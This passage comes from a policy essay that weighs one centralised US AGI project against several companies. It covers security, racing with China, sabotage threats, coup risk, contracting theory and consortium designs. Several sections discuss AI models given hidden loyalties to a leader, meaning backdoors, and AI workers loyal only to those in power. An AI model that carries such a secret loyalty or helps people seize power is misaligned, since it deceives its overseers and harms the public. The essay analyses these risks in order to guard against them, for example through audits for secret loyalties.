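| One project | 20% | 20% |
| One project that attracts many more spies | 40% | 40% |
| Four companies with government help | 5% | 19% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that supporters would have to show that one project is safer than several companies that receive the same government help. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could protect several projects well enough, though they say they are not security experts.

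### Racing at home and abroad

Merging American developers into a single project would end most of the competition between them, though teams inside the project might still race each other. The country would also lose some useful rivalry, since companies look for faults in competitors' models and publish safety research to appear more responsible. Regulation could also slow several companies at once without merging them. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect a single project to reduce domestic racing, but perhaps not by much.

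The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips could lengthen the American lead, and with it the time for safety work. But China could pool its own chips in response, and a merger takes time. If American developers were 24 months from some dangerous capability and China was six and a half months behind them, the lead might change like this:

| What happens | United States | China | American lead |
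|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 24 months | 30.5 months | 6.5 months |
| The US pools its chips and saves four months | 20 months | 30.5 months | 10.5 months |
| China also centralises and saves five months | 20 months | 25.5 months | 5.5 months |
| The American merger also costs two months | 22 months | 25.5 months | 3.5 months |

China's shortage of chips makes a five-month saving harder to achieve, which helps the supporters' case. Secrecy also helps their case, because Chinese developers could not distil a model that the project never released, but the public would not have access to that model either.

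A larger lead makes a country safer only if the country uses the extra time. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a government that had justified a project by the need to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause, however far ahead it was.

### Why rivals might attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence but argue that those assumptions make racing self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, it must be able to defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents. China and Russia would then see an American project as a threat to their survival, and might attack its data centres or chip plants before it was complete.

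Katzke and Futerman see only three ways a US project to build superintelligence could avoid a serious risk of war. First, rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either. Second, the project might stay secret, but others could see its data centres, power use and suppliers. Third, rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety work.

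The argument is weaker if AI improves gradually and rivals can keep up. There would then be less reason to attack, but also less reason for an emergency project to win a decisive advantage. The supporters' case therefore requires progress that is sudden enough to justify the project but not frightening enough to start a war.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. In it, American leaders think developing superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. They go ahead because they see a 20% chance that China will develop it if they hold back, an outcome they consider as bad as losing control. If the project also had an independent 15% chance of provoking an equally disastrous war, its total risk would rise to 23.5% and holding back would be safer. Even without the risk of war, an agreement would be safer than racing if inspections cut the chance of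 a Chinese project below 10%.

Their general model is a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but prefers to race if the other races. The payoffs in their example are:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Let p be the chance that China holds back. The United States can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is better when 10p is greater than 1 + p, so p must be above about 11%. With these payoffs, even inspections that are far from perfect could be enough to make holding back the better choice.

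The result depends on American leaders valuing victory at only 2. If they valued it at 12, racing would be the better choice whatever China did. A country with a large lead is more likely to think this way, because it expects to win well before its rival. Katzke and Futerman answer that war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home would spoil the victory.

Katzke and Futerman's optimism about inspections is less convincing. They expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI, but today's frontier models are commercial products, and companies train them in data centres that also serve customers. Inspectors could count chips from outside but might not know what the chips were being used for. Katzke and Futerman also note that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites.

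Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also oppose an American bid for an AI monopoly, but their argument relies more on threats than on trust. They expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems close to dominance, first through cyberattacks and then, if necessary, through strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks told Lawfare that a Manhattan Project looked like a less robust strategy because neither country could count on a substantial lead.

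Sabotage may be a poor basis for stability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival states to watch the project and disrupt it. A centralised project built to keep out Chinese spies would be too secure to meet the second condition.

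Dependence on Taiwan's chips adds to the danger. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that China might blockade the island to slow an American project, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

The effect of centralising therefore depends on who is ahead:

| Position | What a single American project might gain | Main danger |
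|---|---|---|
| United States far ahead | Time for safety work, and better protection for a model worth stealing | China has the most reason to sabotage it |
| Nearly level | A lead, if pooled chips help more than the merger hurts | Neither side can afford to pause |
| China ahead | A chance to catch up | The United States cuts safety or considers sabotage itself |

The United States leads by about six months, which puts it somewhere between the first two positions. It has technology worth stealing, but little time to spare if a merger goes badly.

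### Who would command it

Aschenbrenner trusts public institutions more than companies. Courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American government for more than two centuries, but he says AI companies' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time they were tested. He also thinks an executive with a private superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government.

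But the restraints he relies on work partly because a president who wanted to seize power illegally would need soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could remove that need. Leaders could replace staff with AI workers loyal only to them, or someone could hide a loyalty in a model that others later trusted. A few people could also keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

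According to Forethought's summary of *AI-enabled coups*, the people most likely to stage such a coup are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. A centralised project would bring all three groups into one organisation. It would also remove the rival companies whose experts might spot a hidden loyalty in an AI system, and whose products give everyone else access to AI nearly as good as the state's.

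Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, sharing access to frontier AI, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A single project could submit to audits, but it would leave the government with no independent domestic supplier of frontier AI.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising is probably harmful on balance because of this concentration of power, though they call the question very uncertain. Their conclusion rests partly on their estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who puts that risk at 50% could accept a greater danger of dictatorship in return for a project that would slow down, but would still need some reason to believe that it would. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which takes the risk of losing control very seriously, rates that risk as high for both a US national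 project and lightly regulated companies. It rates the project as better for preventing misuse by terrorists, but worse for the risks of war and permanent authoritarian rule.

### What competition and openness find

Free-market critics of a single state-led project worry more about bad decisions than about coups. R Street describes markets as a process of discovery and points out that some of today's leading AI companies were unknown a few years ago. The project's managers would have to choose which technical ideas to pursue, and a researcher whose idea they rejected would have no rival laboratory to take it to. The project could run competing teams internally, but the same managers would decide which team got the chips.

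Researchers might also leave. Katzke and Futerman warn that surveillance and isolation could deter the best candidates. Aschenbrenner hopes a sense of duty would bring them in. It may do so during an emergency, but it would probably attract fewer people once the work has lasted several years.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders discovered the Fable 5 jailbreak, and Anthropic had rival models to compare Fable 5 with. A secret monopoly would have no outside researchers and fewer models for comparison. Its managers would also have good reason to keep bad news from the officials who fund them.

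### When a contract cannot specify quality

*The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, sets out a theory of when the state should provide a service itself, with prisons as the main example. A contract can specify the number of guards, but it cannot describe everything that makes a prison safe and humane, so the prison's owner decides whatever the contract does not cover.

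In their model, a manager can look for cost cuts that save c but reduce quality by b, and for improvements worth β to the public. No contract can specify b or β in advance.

A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, so it keeps all the savings (c) and ignores the resulting loss of quality (b). To get paid for an improvement, it has to negotiate with the government. They split the gain (β) equally, so the owner expects β ÷ 2.

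A state manager needs official approval for either kind of change, and the government can carry out part of the idea without the manager who thought of it. The manager therefore bargains over only a fraction λ of the gain, where λ is between 0 and 1, and receives λ × (c − b) ÷ 2 from a cost cut and λ × β ÷ 2 from an improvement.

For example, an AI developer could save $10 million by skipping some safety tests, at an expected cost to the public of $25 million. A private owner would skip them, but a government that counted both the savings and the public cost would not, because society would lose a net $15 million.

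Suppose someone could invent a better test for deception in models. The work would cost the inventor $4 million and be worth $10 million to the public. A private owner would expect to receive $5 million and would go ahead, but if λ is 0.5, a state manager would expect only $2.5 million and would not.

The theory favours state provision when cost-cutting can do serious harm that a contract cannot prevent, and private provision when new ideas matter more. Frontier AI has both features, so the theory does not settle the question, but it suggests dividing the decisions. The state could control testing, security and release, where shortcuts do the most harm, while companies own the models and profit from improving them.

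The model also assumes that officials care about the harm. If the leaders of a national race counted only $5 million of the $25 million in harm, they would approve the cut too. State ownership would then lose its main advantage while still weakening the incentive to improve.

Nuclear weapons are one example of how to divide the decisions. Aschenbrenner notes that American companies make components but are never allowed to possess a complete weapon. This division is harder to copy for AI, because the company that trains a model has the finished product as soon as training ends.

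### Designs that try to reduce the dangers

Several writers have tried to design a project that avoids the worst of these problems:

| Design | Members | Who decides | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| US project with safety features | The US government and the developers it absorbs | Project leaders, with an expert board that can block training | A president could ignore or replace the board |
| Allied public-private partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | Members jointly, under American leadership | Allies depend on American goodwill |
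| Intelsat-style consortium | Countries that invest | Members, with votes linked to investment | The host country could keep the model |
| "CERN for AI" | Any country that joins and pays | One vote per country, if it copies CERN | Decisions are slow, and anyone can copy open results |

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how to make a centralised US project safer, but takes no position on whether the United States should centralise. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject each new model. Staff would report dangerous capabilities every quarter, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. Both engineers and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. An engineer who disagreed with a decision could remain anonymous while a representative argued the case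 until it was resolved.

Fast reporting is realistic. In its first year, an American system for urgent intelligence cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. Enforcing a board's decision is harder. Hadshar and Davidson say they have seen no convincing answer to what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks and balances. They suggest limiting the project to training and testing models, and requiring it to let several private companies adapt and sell versions close to the frontier.

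Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would start with a pilot, expand if the pilot worked, then take in the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Members would get access to advanced chips, and training would move to well-guarded shared sites. Belfield argues that this would be more legitimate and less threatening than a purely American project. Allies might want stronger guarantees now, since the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models cut off British and Japanese users along with everyone else. The plan depends on frontier training continuing to need huge, visible data centres.

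Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), published as work in progress, explores a consortium modelled on Intelsat, which was founded in 1964 to run communications satellites as a commercial service. Intelsat members' votes depended on how much they invested, and the United States began with about 61%. If an AI consortium gave the United States 55% of the votes and required 65% for major decisions, the United States could block any major decision but would need partners with another 10% to pass one.

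Voting rules matter less if all the data centres are in one country, because its government could seize the model. Members could host the machines in several countries and encrypt the weights so that no government could unlock them alone, but someone has to unlock them whenever the model runs. Outsiders might also start a competing project, as the Soviet Union did when it stayed out of Intelsat and helped found Intersputnik in 1971. The stakes could be much higher for AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government, in which case its voting rules would matter to countries that never had a chance to join.

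People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for several plans. CERN is a European physics laboratory that 12 countries founded in 1954. Each member has one vote, larger economies pay more, and the laboratory publishes its results and does no military work. An AI laboratory run this way could study safety openly and might include China. On a similar budget, it would struggle to compete at the frontier, because Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invest more in a day than CERN's annual budget.

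Under a stricter plan, which three researchers proposed in 2023, a Multinational AGI Consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. That would end the race between countries if everyone complied. It would also concentrate power more than any national project, and the United States and China would both have to give up their own programmes.

### Whether centralisation is inevitable

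Aschenbrenner thinks a government project will happen whether or not people want one, and that officials should therefore start early and do it well. Hadshar and Davidson agree that an early start would be better if centralisation were certain, but they doubt that it is certain.

Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, though not necessarily to one. If training a frontier model costs $30 billion and such models earn $100 billion in total, three developers that share the revenue equally get about $33 billion each, enough to cover the cost. A fourth developer would reduce each share to $25 billion, which is less than the cost of training.

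One company could also pull far ahead by automating its own research. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Training compute has recently grown 3.3 times a year, so a tenfold gap represents about 23 months of progress from hardware alone, and less once algorithms are included. The rule would therefore limit the leader's advantage but still leave it a head start of perhaps a year or more.

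National security will probably bring governments closer to developers, but contracts, partnerships and control of release can do that without a merger.

### What should change each side's mind

Supporters and opponents disagree partly about facts that officials could investigate before committing to a project:

| Question | Evidence against one project | Evidence for one project |
|---|---|---|
| Can companies protect their models? | Several companies withstand long attacks by government testers | Only a government site withstands them |
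| Can rules slow domestic racing? | Developers accept the same delays and keep to them | Developers repeatedly break binding safety rules to get ahead |
| How would China respond? | It centralises too, or prepares to sabotage the project | It lacks the chips to speed up, and talks reduce the risk of attack |
| How fast does AI improve? | Rivals keep catching up within months | One developer makes a sudden jump that others cannot match |
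| Can anyone restrain the project? | Its leaders can use the best model without outside consent | Courts, Congress and independent auditors can stop them in practice |

If company security or domestic rules failed, the case for centralising would be stronger, but it would still be too weak if the project's leaders could use the best model without anyone else's agreement. Good controls at home would not justify centralising either if the project was likely to start a war. Even opponents might accept a temporary project if one developer suddenly pulled far ahead and could not secure its model, provided that Congress set an end date and required the project to return the work to several companies.

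Better protection for model weights and reliable audits for hidden loyalties would be useful whether the government chooses a single project or leaves development to several companies. The government could test the auditors by having one team secretly train a model to favour a particular official, then asking independent teams to identify it among a group of normal models. If they often missed it, officials would have a strong reason not to depend on a single model from a single project.
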